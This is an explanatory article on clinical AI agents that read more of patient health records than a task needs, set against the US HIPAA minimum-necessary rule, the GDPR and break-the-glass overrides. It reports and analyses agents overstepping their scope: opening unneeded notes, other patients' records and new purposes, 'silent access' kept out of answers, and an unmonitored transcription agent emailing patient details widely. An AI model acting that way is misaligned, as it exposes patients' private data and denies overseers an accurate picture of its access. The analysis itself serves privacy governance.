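# Scope creep by clinical AI agents and the minimum-necessary standard

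## How patient records are read, by people and by AI agents

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software system in which a hospital or clinic keeps its patients' records. Doctors, nurses and clerks read it to do their work, and some hospitals now let AI agents read it too. A clinical AI agent is a language model that carries out a health care task by choosing and calling tools, including ones that read the EHR. The agent selects which parts of the record to read, and it can retrieve far more than the task needs without the excess showing in its answer. This excess reading is called scope creep. In the United States, it can conflict with the minimum-necessary standard, a privacy rule that limits the use of health information to what a purpose reasonably needs. The rule has exceptions, the main one being for treatment.

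### What a record holds, and how a clinician opens it

*Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits*, a US government guide, describes the EHR as a digital version of the paper chart. It usually contains diagnoses, past illnesses and operations, progress notes, test results, vital signs, prescriptions, allergies, X-rays and scans, and insurance and billing details. One record can combine material from current and former doctors, pharmacies, laboratories, and school and workplace clinics, so the record of a patient with a sprained wrist may include twenty years of unrelated history.

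Nearly everything in a patient record is protected health information (PHI), meaning health information that someone can link to a person and that the US privacy law HIPAA covers. HHS, the US health department, includes any information about a person's past, present or future health, care or payment for care, whether on a screen, on paper or in speech, if it identifies the person or could reasonably be used to identify them.

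A clinician who opens a patient's chart usually reads little of it. *Call me Dr Ishmael* (Patterson, Hekman and colleagues, 2024) describes how emergency physicians commonly begin with a "chart biopsy", in which they spend a few minutes at most looking through earlier notes for history that could matter today. They often take on three or more new patients an hour, which leaves about 20 minutes per patient for everything from the examination to the discharge instructions. Across 730,968 visits to two Wisconsin emergency departments that share an EHR, the median patient arrived with 5 notes in 2006 and with 359 in 2022, or about 58,700 words. Nearly one in five recent charts was longer than *Moby Dick*, even without laboratory and radiology reports. Doctors facing that much text read only a sample of it, so lack of time works as a crude privacy limit. No hospital designed this limit, and it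 applies whether or not the skipped pages mattered.

Each time a user opens a chart, the EHR's access log records who opened which patient's data and when. A bare entry doesn't include the reason. Opening a record with valid credentials but without a work reason is called snooping. A nurse who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity leaves the same kind of entry as a nurse who is treating that neighbour.

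### How an agent reads the same record

Outside software commonly reads an electronic health record (EHR) through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard data format and interface. HL7, the organisation that publishes the standard, compares it to a filing cabinet. Each drawer is labelled with one type of information, and each numbered folder in the drawer contains one form in a set layout. A program can search a drawer for folders that meet certain criteria, or read a copy of a specific folder. Under the standard, the program sends a GET web request to search or read, and a POST request to add something new.

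A tool call is one such request by an agent. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) provides a test environment that makes the cycle of requests and responses easy to follow. One physician-written task is to find a patient's most recent magnesium level within the last 24 hours. The model receives the task and descriptions of nine functions, such as searches for laboratory results, diagnoses and medication orders. It plans a laboratory search and sends a request like `GET Observation?patient=S1234567&code=MG`. The server returns the matching results, and the surrounding program feeds the raw response back into the model. The model compares the time stamps and either sends another request or finishes with a single number. The environment allows at most eight rounds.

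When an agent looks up a patient's magnesium level, the answer is one number, but the model receives everything the server sends. If the request omits the short code for magnesium, it covers all of the patient's observations, a data type that HL7 uses for vital signs, laboratory results and psychological assessments.

Half of the benchmark's 100 tasks involve only reading the record, while the other half end in a change to it, such as an order for potassium after a low result. In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025), Jonathan Chen, the benchmark's senior author, treats the ability to act as what distinguishes an agent from a chatbot, since an agent could retrieve the data, reason about it and enter the order itself.

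### A patient at triage

Ms Brandt, an invented patient aged 36, walks into an emergency department short of breath, with a pulse of 118. Before anyone fully assesses her, a nurse has to triage her, which means judging how urgent her case is relative to other patients'. The nurse uses the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent. In the Wisconsin data of Patterson and colleagues, about 61% of visits were level 3, 21% were level 2 and fewer than 1% were level 1. Ms Brandt could plausibly be a 2 or a 3. Her breathlessness and fast pulse may come from a panic attack or from a blood clot in the lung, which can kill.

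Seven years ago she had such a clot, ten days after a termination of pregnancy. A person who has had one clot is more likely to have another, so this is probably the most useful fact in her record. It appears only in an old discharge letter, in a sentence that also mentions the termination, and not in her coded list of diagnoses. Such gaps are common. *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (Çinar-Koraş, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) cites a large primary care database in which only 13% of the clinical concepts in free-text notes had a counterpart in the coded fields.

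The nurse most needs to read a sentence that Ms Brandt may especially want to keep from strangers. A filter that hides notes on reproductive history would also hide the mention of the clot.

### Three forms of scope creep

Whether a given page is in scope depends on the task, and an agent can exceed its task in three directions.

- **More of one record.** A radiologist wants Ms Brandt's latest kidney function before a scan. The agent retrieves that value and also her counselling notes and the discharge letter. The letter belongs to the triage task but not to this one.
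- **More patients.** A doctor asks whether clots run in the family. Ms Brandt's mother is a patient at the same hospital, and the agent opens the mother's record to find out.
- **New purposes.** After triage, the agent reuses the discharge letter to check whether Ms Brandt qualifies for a research study. HHS defines treatment, payment and health care operations (quality reviews, audits, business planning) as separate purposes, and research is a further one.

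The second example looks much like snooping, but an agent has no curiosity, which is what leads an employee to open a neighbour's chart. In each of these examples, the agent's extra reading has some connection to a task. The agent also lacks the main restraint on an employee, which is that reading takes time and effort.

At Duke University Health System in North Carolina, an agent called Scout answers questions about a patient's record and cites the source notes. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median task used 0.63 million tokens (the word fragments in which a language model processes text) among the heaviest users and 0.39 million among the rest. The notes of the median Wisconsin patient in 2022 came to about 98,000 tokens. These figures are not strictly comparable, since a task's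 token count can include instructions, output and text that the model processes more than once. But they suggest that an agent could read an ordinary chart in full with well under the number of tokens a routine question uses. The median Scout task took 40 seconds, and by September 2026 it cost nine cents.

Tasks that searched a patient's whole history had a median cost of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for tasks that searched the last 30 days. Between May and July 2026, Duke phased out the "all-time" option in favor of a two-year window. Yeh and colleagues report this change in their account of costs and do not present it as a privacy measure. If cost was the reason, that reason is getting weaker, because the price per task has kept falling. The two-year window would also have excluded Ms Brandt's letter, which is seven years old.

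Agents may also gather information before working out what they need. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, examined the reasoning that models wrote before opening patient identifiers they did not need. It often referred to the user's instructions or a decision to gather all information before answering, though such text is weak evidence of what drove the model. Excess access is hard to spot in practice because the unneeded data can stay out of the answer entirely. Lee and colleagues call this silent access, and recommend that access logs record the purpose and task of each tool call an agent makes.

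### How far deployment has gone

Surveys differ widely on how many health systems already run agents. Microsoft's *Assessing healthcare's agentic AI readiness* presents research published in January 2026, in which 43% of senior US health care executives reported pilots or tests and only 3% had agents in live workflows. In *Health care's emerging risk*, Bettelheim (2026) reports on an autumn survey of 250 officials responsible for health security and AI strategy, conducted for the security vendor Imprivata. In that survey, 28% had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. The surveys asked different people, and both companies have something to sell, so the difference between 3% and 28% does not reliably measure growth. For generative AI more broadly, *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 31.5% of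 2,174 US hospitals already had some form of it in their EHR in 2024.

The Imprivata survey also found that 72% of the leaders surveyed knew of AI tools or agents that staff had deployed without formal IT approval, though this figure doesn't measure the share of agents that lack approval. Bettelheim describes a 2024 case in Ontario in which an unmonitored transcription agent joined a hospital physicians' meeting through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

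University Medicine Essen, in Germany, runs an agent that has very broad reading access by design. The hospital's FHIR server holds 1.97 billion items on about 1.7 million people. Clinicians define the fields they want to fill, such as a diagnosis date or genetic test result. For each field, the agent searches the patient's entire record by meaning, lists documents with short previews, opens the promising ones and queries the structured data until it has enough evidence to answer with citations. The median patient has 52 documents and 406 structured data points. For the top 1% of patients, those figures are at least 937 and more than 37,000. The model runs on the hospital's own machines, and a clinician checks each value before it enters the documentation.

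Çinar-Koraş and colleagues report that an earlier version of the system restricted the agent's search by hospital visit, date range and document category, but these filters failed because the underlying labels were missing or wrong. Of the documents linked to a visit, 56.5% carried a date outside that visit. Only 1.9% of documents named an author. The hospital used over 1,000 document categories, many of which differed only in wording. The team therefore dropped scoping by visit and let the agent judge relevance from content. In a study of 99 lymphoma patients, physicians accepted 96.5% of the 7,326 values the agent returned, counting fields it correctly left empty. The team did not test a narrower system for comparison, so it is unclear how much of that accuracy came from access to the whole record. The failure of the filters is the more troubling finding for anyone who wants to limit an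 agent to the relevant documents, because such a limit depends on labels that identify them.

Duke instead limits each Scout task to one patient's record, and the system logs the task with its user, patient, response and citations. During a security review, testers tried to extract data across patients and failed. This limit addresses the case of Ms Brandt's mother, but the agent can still read anything in the record within the chosen time window, and the task is not tied to a purpose. Between September 2025 and August 2026, 2,635 people ran 80,465 tasks on the records of 37,002 patients. Yeh and colleagues used a language model to classify the prompts by purpose. It classified 92.5% as direct clinical care, 2.1% as research, 1.1% as administration and 1.0% as quality or compliance work. For 3.1%, the purpose was unclear from the prompt.

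Both hospitals built their own agents, but it is getting easier for others to deploy them. In October 2026, Epic, whose EHR Duke uses, released a feature that lets its own agents, and custom agents that its customers build, retrieve information and perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). Epic also plans to let outside agents connect to its software in 2027, but has not specified which functions they will reach (Deans, 2026, *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*). Seth Howard, who leads research and development at Epic, said that patients and health systems decide which applications connect to their information, and that the company cannot act as gatekeeper for all of them.

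## What the minimum-necessary standard requires, and where treatment is exempt

If Epic cannot act as gatekeeper, hospitals have to decide what an agent may read. In the United States, the minimum-necessary standard governs much of that decision. The HIPAA Privacy Rule sets out the duty and its exceptions in 45 CFR 164.502(b), and lists what an organisation must do to meet the duty in 45 CFR 164.514(d). The main guidance on both, HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, dates from December 2002 and was revised in April 2003. It concerns human staff and does not address software that chooses what to open.

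### The duty and its six exceptions

The Privacy Rule applies to "covered entities", which are health plans, clearinghouses that process claims data, and most health care providers. It also applies to their business associates, the outside companies that handle PHI on their behalf. Section 164.502(b) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires both groups to make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to the minimum necessary for the intended purpose.

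The duty covers using health information inside the organisation, disclosing it to someone outside, and requesting it from another covered entity or business associate. HIPAA's definition of use includes merely examining the information, so when an agent opens Ms Brandt's counselling notes and leaves them out of its answer, the hospital has still used them.

The rule sets no fixed amount of information. A hospital has to name a purpose to determine the minimum, and a vague purpose yields a larger one. Finding a patient's latest kidney function requires one number, but preparing her for radiology could plausibly require her allergies, implants, pregnancy status and earlier scans. Whoever words the agent's task therefore strongly influences the limit.

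The standard does not apply to:

- disclosures to, or requests by, a health care provider for treatment;
- uses or disclosures made to the patient;
- uses or disclosures that the patient has authorised in the form HIPAA prescribes;
- disclosures to HHS for enforcement;
- uses or disclosures that another law requires;
- uses or disclosures that HIPAA's own rules require, such as the mandatory fields in a standard electronic claim.

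Four of these exceptions expressly cover uses, but the treatment exception covers only a provider's requests and other organisations' disclosures to a provider. It does not cover how a provider uses information internally.

### What a hospital has to put in writing

For internal uses, a hospital must limit access by role. Under § 164.514(d) (eCFR, *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*), it must identify the people or classes of people in its workforce who need PHI for their duties. For each class, it must identify the categories of PHI they need and any conditions on their access, then make reasonable efforts to limit access accordingly. For example, a hospital might let billing clerks see diagnoses, procedures and insurance details but not psychiatric consultations. HHS does not require case-by-case review of uses.

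The requirements for disclosures and requests depend on whether they are routine. For a type of disclosure it makes repeatedly, a hospital needs a policy, which can be a standard protocol, that limits the PHI to what the purpose reasonably needs. For example, if an insurer always requires the same proof before a knee replacement, the hospital can send the same three documents each time. For non-routine disclosures, the hospital must develop criteria and review each case individually against them. The same rules apply to the hospital's own requests to other covered entities.

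In its 2008 answer *How may the HIPAA Privacy Rule’s minimum necessary standard apply*, HHS wrote that networks through which hospitals exchange records can automate the standard for routine exchanges through protocols, business rules and standardised data, while complex or non-routine exchanges may need individual review. An agent's work doesn't fit neatly into either category. The agent may repeat a task a thousand times a week but write new queries each time, so two runs can retrieve different things. The regulation applies the word "routine" to a type of disclosure, which favours classifying the task as a whole rather than each run. A hospital could then fix in advance which kinds of data the agent may disclose for that task. But if the agent may send whatever it judges useful, the hospital has no protocol for that recurring task, and it is hard to see how that meets the rule.

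A hospital can sometimes let the requester judge how much data is needed. If doing so is reasonable in the circumstances, the hospital may accept that a request is already the minimum when it comes from another covered entity, or from a researcher with the right documents. It may also accept the word of a public official in certain cases, or of a professional who works for the hospital or for one of its business associates. HHS stresses that the hospital never has to rely on the requester. This arrangement assumes that someone on the requesting side thought about what was needed. If an insurer's AI agent asks for "all relevant notes" and a hospital's AI agent accepts the request as the minimum, nobody may have thought about it, and relying on the request looks hard to defend as reasonable.

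A covered entity also may not use, disclose or request an entire medical record under the standard unless it has specifically justified the whole record as the amount reasonably necessary. According to the short answers in HHS's *Minimum Necessary*, it doesn't need to justify each case separately if its policies document that certain purposes require the whole record. A US hospital using an agent like the one at Essen, which searches everything for every field, would need such documentation for any purpose the standard covers. It would also have to show, rather than assume, that the model performs better with more context for that purpose.

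### Treatment outside the hospital and inside it

The treatment exemption covers exchanges with other providers but not internal uses, so the common shorthand "minimum necessary doesn't apply to treatment" is only partly right.

Suppose Ms Brandt's old discharge letter is at another hospital. The treatment exemption covers both the triage nurse's request for the letter and the other hospital's disclosure of it. The nurse may also request her entire record from that hospital. HHS notes that providers who exchange records through a network may adopt limits even for treatment, but the Privacy Rule doesn't require them to.

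In the running example, the letter sits in the nurse's own hospital. Opening it is a use, so the standard applies, and the hospital meets it through a role-based policy. In HHS's example of such a policy, a hospital may let doctors, nurses and others involved in treatment have the entire medical record, "as needed". The nurse can read the letter in either case, so the difference hardly matters to her.

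How much of the record an agent may read depends on how "as needed" is interpreted. On a permissive reading, the phrase explains why the policy is lawful. Treating staff have unpredictable needs, so the hospital opens the whole record to the role and sets no further limit. An agent working for a triage nurse could then read every page in every triage. On a stricter reading, "as needed" is a continuing condition. The role gives access to the whole record, but each use still has to serve the patient's care, so an agent that opens counselling notes while fetching a kidney value goes too far, even under a treating doctor's credentials.

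The stricter reading fits the regulation better. Section 164.502(b) ties the limit to the intended purpose of the use, and § 164.514(d) lets a hospital attach conditions to a role's access. HHS doesn't require anyone to review each use in advance, but a use can still exceed what is necessary. Even so, the hospital only has to make reasonable efforts, so a sensible written policy gives it a decent defence if an agent occasionally reads too much. That defence would be weaker if the hospital knew its agent routinely opened whole charts to look up single values.

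Treatment is also a wide category. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *HIPAA Privacy Rule in Focus* (2025), HHS counted the coordination and management of care as treatment in an August 2025 answer on value-based care (arrangements that pay providers for patients' outcomes). HIPAA Journal quotes HHS as permitting disclosures for a provider's treatment activities "regardless of to whom the disclosure is made". This permission only means that the hospital may share PHI without the patient's authorisation. The exemption from the minimum-necessary standard is narrower, because it applies only when a provider receives or requests the information. A hospital may therefore be free to send PHI to a non-provider for treatment but still have to limit it to the minimum necessary.

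### The rule applied to five tasks

The table applies the legal text and HHS's guidance to five jobs a hospital might give an agent. The guidance does not discuss these cases, so the entries are interpretations. Prior authorisation is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it.

| Task | Does the standard bind? | Who decides what is needed? | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
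| Emergency triage | Yes, for reading the hospital's own record. No, for requesting records from another provider. | The hospital, in its policy for treating staff; within that policy, the nurse or the agent | Whether "as needed" limits each read by an agent |
| Appointment scheduling | Yes, as an internal use | The hospital, in its policy for scheduling staff | Whether the agent may read clinical notes to judge urgency or the length of a visit |
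| Prior authorisation | Yes, apart from fields that HIPAA's transaction standards require | The insurer in its request and the hospital in its protocol; the hospital may rely on the insurer where that is reasonable | Whether the agent may search the whole record for supporting evidence |
| Quality reporting | Yes, unless another law requires the report | The hospital, usually from the definition of the quality measure | Whether unreliable coding justifies reading free-text notes |
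| Vendor's product improvement | Yes, if HIPAA and the contract allow the use at all | The hospital, in its contract with the vendor | Whether the work counts as the vendor's own "management and administration" |

Scheduling looks like the simplest case. A hospital could meet the standard by giving the agent the same screens as a booking clerk, which show the patient's name, contact details, referral and type of appointment. This gets harder when the hospital wants the agent to do more than a clerk. To find Ms Brandt an early slot because of her history, the agent needs some of that history. One could call this coordination of care and therefore treatment. The minimum-necessary limit would still apply, because the agent is using the information internally, but the label might let the hospital assign the agent to a role with much wider access.

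The treatment exemption doesn't cover a prior authorisation request, because the disclosure is for payment and goes to an insurer. If Ms Brandt's doctor wanted her on a long-term blood thinner, for example, the insurer might ask for proof of an earlier clot. That proof is in her discharge letter, in the same sentence that mentions the termination, so an agent that attached the letter would tell the insurer about the termination too. A signed statement from the doctor that she had a clot in her lung seven years ago would probably be enough. If the insurer insisted on the letter, the hospital could rely on that request, provided it was reasonable, or black out the part of the sentence that mentions the termination.

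Before the disclosure, the agent may have read everything else in the record to find the letter, and that reading is itself a use for payment. A hospital can argue that nobody can find the one supporting line without looking through the rest. A patient could answer that a search function might return only the matching passages, and that this is easier for software than for a clerk.

In quality reporting, a hospital might measure how many patients with a clot in the lung got a follow-up appointment. This is a health care operation, so the standard applies unless a law requires the report. Coded diagnoses would be a narrower source than notes, but Ms Brandt's clot is missing from her coded list, so a count based on codes would leave her out. The hospital therefore has a fair argument for letting the agent read notes. It can reduce the intrusion by using a limited data set, which leaves out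 names, street addresses, record numbers and other direct identifiers. Under § 164.514(e), a hospital may use or disclose a limited data set for research, public health or health care operations if the recipient signs an agreement. The data set can keep dates, towns and postal codes, which are useful for counting follow-ups, but it is still PHI.

Whether a vendor may use patients' records to improve its product depends first on its contract with the hospital. The contract must establish what the vendor may do with PHI. It may not authorise anything that would break the Privacy Rule if the hospital did it, with two exceptions: the vendor may use PHI for its own proper management and administration, and it may combine data from several clients for those clients' health care operations. Vendors have an interest in reading the first exception broadly. It seems to cover keeping the service running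 and fixing its faults for the hospital. Training a new model to sell to others is much harder to justify under that exception, and a cautious hospital would exclude it in the contract.

Training also causes a problem when the contract ends, because the vendor must then return or destroy all the PHI it still holds, if feasible. Removing what a model has learned from a file of notes is harder than deleting the file. If neither return nor destruction is feasible, the contract's protections continue, and the vendor may use the information only for the purposes that make return or destruction infeasible.

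The Privacy Rule, including its minimum-necessary standard, does not cover de-identified data. To de-identify data, the hospital can have a qualified expert determine that the risk of re-identification is very small, or remove eighteen kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and small-area postal codes. Removing these is manageable in a table, but a discharge letter that describes an unusual illness and names the patient's employer needs more care.

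### Workforce, business associate or neither

The role-based duties in § 164.514(d) apply to people in a hospital's workforce, so it matters whether an agent counts as part of that workforce. HIPAA defines the workforce as employees, volunteers, trainees and other persons whose conduct at work the organisation directly controls, whether or not it pays them.

The agent does not meet HIPAA's definition of workforce, which covers only persons, meaning human beings and legal entities such as companies. A hospital must also train its workforce and sanction members who break its policies, and it cannot discipline a program in the sense the rule intends. There are still reasons to include the agent. The hospital directs its work closely, gives it credentials and can withdraw them. Treating it as a member of staff would also usefully require the hospital to write down which categories of PHI the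 agent needs.

A business associate is also a person, so the agent cannot be one, but its supplier can. If a company hosts the agent and receives PHI to perform a service for the hospital, the company is a business associate and needs a contract. There may be no business associate if the hospital runs the model on its own machines and no outsider sees the data.

The remaining view is that an agent is equipment, legally closer to a search engine than to a nurse. Its reads are then the hospital's own uses, so § 164.502(b) covers them. This view fits the text best, but it leaves a gap because the role-based policies apply to the human who started the agent. A triage nurse's agent gets the same access she has, which may be the whole record, even when she has asked it for one number. An agent that runs every night on a schedule has no user whose role could set its access. The regulation doesn't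 stop a hospital from closing the gap voluntarily, either by writing a policy for each agent task or by making narrower access a condition of using an agent.

The treatment exemption may not apply when a vendor hosts the agent. The hospital sends Ms Brandt's record to a software company so that the company's model can help with triage. The disclosure is for treatment, but the company is not a health care provider, so on a literal reading the exemption doesn't cover the disclosure, and the hospital would have to limit what it sends.

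The vendor could reply by citing HHS's 2008 answer, in which HHS accepts that exchanges "to or through" a network may fall outside the standard when the network's main purpose is to move records between providers for treatment, even though the network is a business associate. The vendor could claim that, as the agent's host, it is likewise a conduit for the provider's own treatment work. The analogy is incomplete because a network always delivers the records to another provider, while a hosted agent takes the record from a hospital and returns an answer to the same hospital. Until HHS or a court addresses the point, the safer course is to treat the disclosure to the vendor as subject to the standard.

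### Psychotherapy notes, substance-use records and reproductive care

Some records have stricter rules, and for them the treatment exemption matters less because the limit comes from elsewhere.

Psychotherapy notes are a mental health professional's notes on what a patient said in counselling, kept separate from the rest of the record. They don't include medication, session times, test results or summaries of diagnosis, symptoms and progress. Under § 164.508, a hospital generally needs the patient's written authorisation to use or disclose psychotherapy notes, even for treatment. The main exception for treatment lets the professional who wrote the notes use them. Other exceptions cover supervised counselling training, the hospital's defence in a lawsuit the patient brings, and a few purposes such as preventing a serious threat.

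Whether Ms Brandt's counselling notes qualify for the protection depends on where her counsellor filed them. If the counsellor keeps them separate from the general chart, a triage agent should have no access to them. If the counsellor typed them into the chart, they are ordinary PHI, however intimate. An agent that searches by meaning across every data store it can reach would ignore that boundary unless the hospital enforces it in the software.

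Substance-use treatment records from certain federally assisted programmes come under a separate regulation, 42 CFR Part 2, which traditionally required the patient's consent for disclosures that HIPAA would allow without it. HHS relaxed this requirement in 2024. According to ICD10monitor's *Important HIPAA Changes You Should Know About*, a patient can now give one consent for treatment, payment and health care operations, and a hospital that receives the records can pass them on under HIPAA's rules. Restrictions on using the records in legal proceedings against the patient remain. The changes also affect the many hospitals that run no such programme but receive records from one. All covered entities had to update their privacy notices by February 16, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Critical Deadline to Update Notices of Privacy Practices*.

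Whether Part 2 applies depends more on a record's source than on its content. If an emergency doctor writes that a patient drinks heavily, the note is generally ordinary PHI. If the same fact appears in a letter from a Part 2 programme, there are conditions on how it can be used and disclosed. An agent cannot reliably tell the two apart from the wording, so the hospital has to track each document's source.

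Ms Brandt's termination has less federal protection than a reader of the eCFR might think. In June 2025, in *Purl v. HHS*, a federal court in Texas struck down nationwide a 2024 prohibition on using or disclosing PHI to investigate or punish people for lawful reproductive care, though the eCFR still prints it. Even in force, the prohibition would not have stopped a triage nurse or her agent from reading the letter, because it concerned investigations and liability. State law may add protection.

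### The European comparison

Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets out principles that apply to nearly all handling of personal data, including two that are relevant to agents. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and not to process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes. Data minimisation requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose.

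The GDPR has no treatment exemption from data minimisation. Article 9 allows a hospital to process health data to provide care if professionals bound by secrecy do the work or are responsible for it, but the hospital must still meet the minimisation requirement in Article 5. That requirement applies whether or not the data leave the organisation, so the American distinction between a letter in the hospital's own record and one held across town would not arise in this form. A request to another hospital for Ms Brandt's whole history would need a reason.

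In practice the gap is smaller than it looks. Care is a broad purpose, and data must be "adequate" for that purpose as well as limited, so a triage agent without the record of an earlier clot would have too little data. Article 5 also treats further processing for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if suitable safeguards are in place, and member states may add their own conditions for health data.

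The two regimes differ most in what the organisation has to prove. Under the GDPR, the hospital must demonstrate that it follows the regulation's principles. Article 25 also requires it to set up its systems so that, by default, they process only the data each specific purpose needs, which limits the amount of data, the extent of processing and who can access the data. The hospital in Essen has a serious justification for its agent's broad searches, because its earlier filters failed. A regulator could still ask why a search for a genetic test result should have access to all the other documents, and whether anyone had tried a narrower design with better labels. HIPAA's role-based policies allow a hospital to answer a similar question by job title, while the GDPR's wording points to an answer for each purpose.

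### Where the US rule changes stand

In January 2021, HHS proposed Privacy Rule changes that included a new exception to the minimum-necessary standard. It would have covered disclosures to, and requests by, a health plan or provider for care coordination and case management for an individual patient. The exception would have mattered most for insurers. An insurer's care manager isn't a health care provider who gives treatment, so the existing rule requires the care manager to limit requests to what the work needs. Under the exception, the insurer's agent could have asked a hospital for a member's full record.

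The wider proposal is now a final rule. It was published on November 19, 2026, and takes effect on January 19, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Compliance is due 180 days after the effective date, with more time to change some contracts with business associates (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). Until the rule takes effect, the six exceptions listed above are the law.

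According to *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026), the final rule includes a new permission, § 164.506(c)(6), that will let covered entities disclose PHI without authorisation to social services agencies, community organisations and providers of home-based care to coordinate an individual's care. This permission is separate from the proposed exception to the minimum-necessary standard. A permission determines whether a hospital may share information, and the standard then limits how much it may share. The proposed exception, which would be the seventh, applies only if the final text of § 164.502(b) includes it.

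The new permission could make the standard more demanding for some agents. Suppose a hospital's agent contacts a housing charity because a patient's damp flat is making her asthma worse. The charity is neither a provider nor a covered entity, so under the existing text the treatment exemption doesn't apply. For the same reason, the hospital can't rely on the charity's view of what it needs, as it could with an insurer. The hospital has to decide for itself to tell the charity about the asthma and not the rest of the chart.

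HHS has not finished its other large project, an update of the HIPAA Security Rule that it proposed in January 2025. The Security Rule covers how organisations protect electronic PHI, including by logging access to it, but does not define how much of a record a task needs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS moved the projected date of the final amendments from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the project as a long-term action. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that such dates are planning estimates and that the existing Security Rule applies until then. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) recount that in December 2025 more than 100 health care organisations asked the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., to withdraw the proposal entirely, partly because of the cost of compliance.

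## Break-the-glass: how emergency override works

HIPAA lets a hospital attach conditions to a role's access, and break-the-glass is one such condition. The EHR restricts all or part of a chart, but a user can open it by giving a reason, and the EHR marks the access for review.

### Why hospitals prefer an override to a block

Patient record systems allow doubtful requests by default, according to Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian thesis on access control in hospitals. Most safety-critical systems, such as air traffic control or banking, refuse them. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) explains that care is too unpredictable for strict access rules, and that in a crisis the availability of information matters more than privacy. If a block hides Ms Brandt's discharge letter, the nurse may send her back to the waiting room with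 a blood clot that could kill her. That would be worse than the loss of privacy if the wrong person read the letter, though the hospital can't undo either harm.

Blocking access also disrupts routine work. In a survey of 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers that Hystad cites, 26.5% said that missing access had kept them from doing tasks. Staff who lack access find ways around the rules. *Reconciling security and care in digital medicine* describes two small Swedish hospitals where staff stuck passwords above their computers, wrote one on a consultation room's wall, and left the patient registration system logged on for everyone. A shared login is worse for privacy than an override because the access log records the wrong person.

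### One override, from click to review

*Modelling Access Control for Healthcare Information Systems* (Ferreira, 2010) describes an override that a hospital in Porto, Portugal, added in 2009 to comply with a law on genetic information. The hospital named 11 doctors who could open genetic reports freely. Any other doctor who clicked on one saw a warning that the report contained genetic information and that they were not authorised to read it. The list of reports did not mark the genetic ones, so a doctor could trigger the warning by accident.

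The doctor could proceed only after picking a reason from a list or writing one. The software recorded the user, the report, the time and the reason, and also recorded when a doctor turned back. Each week the hospital's clinical board received an email listing the unauthorised accesses, and the system stored the board's acknowledgement of reading it.

Hystad lists other common safeguards. The user may have to re-enter a password, which helps confirm that the person at the keyboard is the one who logged in. Access expires after a set time, and some systems open only part of the chart, so the user must repeat the override to see more. Time limits vary a good deal. At Sørlandet hospital in southern Norway, an ordinary exception lasted one day unless the user changed the setting. At the US provider Salem Health, a user who has overridden the restriction on a confidential patient doesn't see the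 warning for that patient again for seven days, according to *Epic's Break the Glass function* (Alley, 2023).

### What sets off the warning

Many US hospitals restrict access to certain patients' charts. Salem Health's warning covers patients marked as confidential and employees who are patients, though staff in exempt departments can skip it for confidential patients. Texas Children's also often uses the override for employees' charts. At UNC Health Care in North Carolina, patients can request the protection, but staff may still open such a chart for treatment or another appropriate purpose, according to its *EPIC Access Monitoring* (2018). The American Medical Association argues in *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* for restricting only the charts of employees who ask, because restricting every employee's chart by default adds a step that takes clinicians'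 time away from patients.

Porto restricted access by type of data, so the rest of the chart stayed open. Australia's national record system instead lets patients mark individual records as restricted and protect them with an access code. A law defines when providers may bypass these controls in an emergency, according to *Formal Verification of Access Control Model for My Health Record System* (2020).

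Norway's code of conduct for health data, which *Fact sheet 14* summarises, bases access more on the user's actual involvement with the patient than on the user's job. The EHR at Sørlandet opens a chart automatically if, for example, the patient is on the user's ward or has an appointment there. Other users must state why they need it. For ordinary work that the rules don't cover, they choose a reason from a list, which the system calls "green light" access. For emergencies, they use a separate "blue light" override, which requires a written explanation.

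These variants would affect Ms Brandt's triage nurse differently. A restriction on the patient would stop the nurse when she opened the chart. A restriction on reproductive data would stop her only when she opened the discharge letter, and only if someone had labelled the letter correctly. The Norwegian rule probably wouldn't stop her at all, since Ms Brandt is a patient in her department.

### How often staff override

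Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on overrides and found that overrides were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptional. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff had authorised themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records. About 45% of users had authorised themselves in this way.

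Hystad reports later counts that are lower but still large. At eight hospitals in central Norway, staff used the general exception 54,096 times in one month, for 17% of all chart openings. They used the emergency override 67 times, roughly once in 5,000 openings. At Rikshospitalet in Oslo, the general exception accounted for about 15% of opened documents. In Hystad's own data from Sørlandet, staff made 33,577 exceptional openings in August and September 2013, about 550 a day, and only 180 of them were blue-light emergencies.

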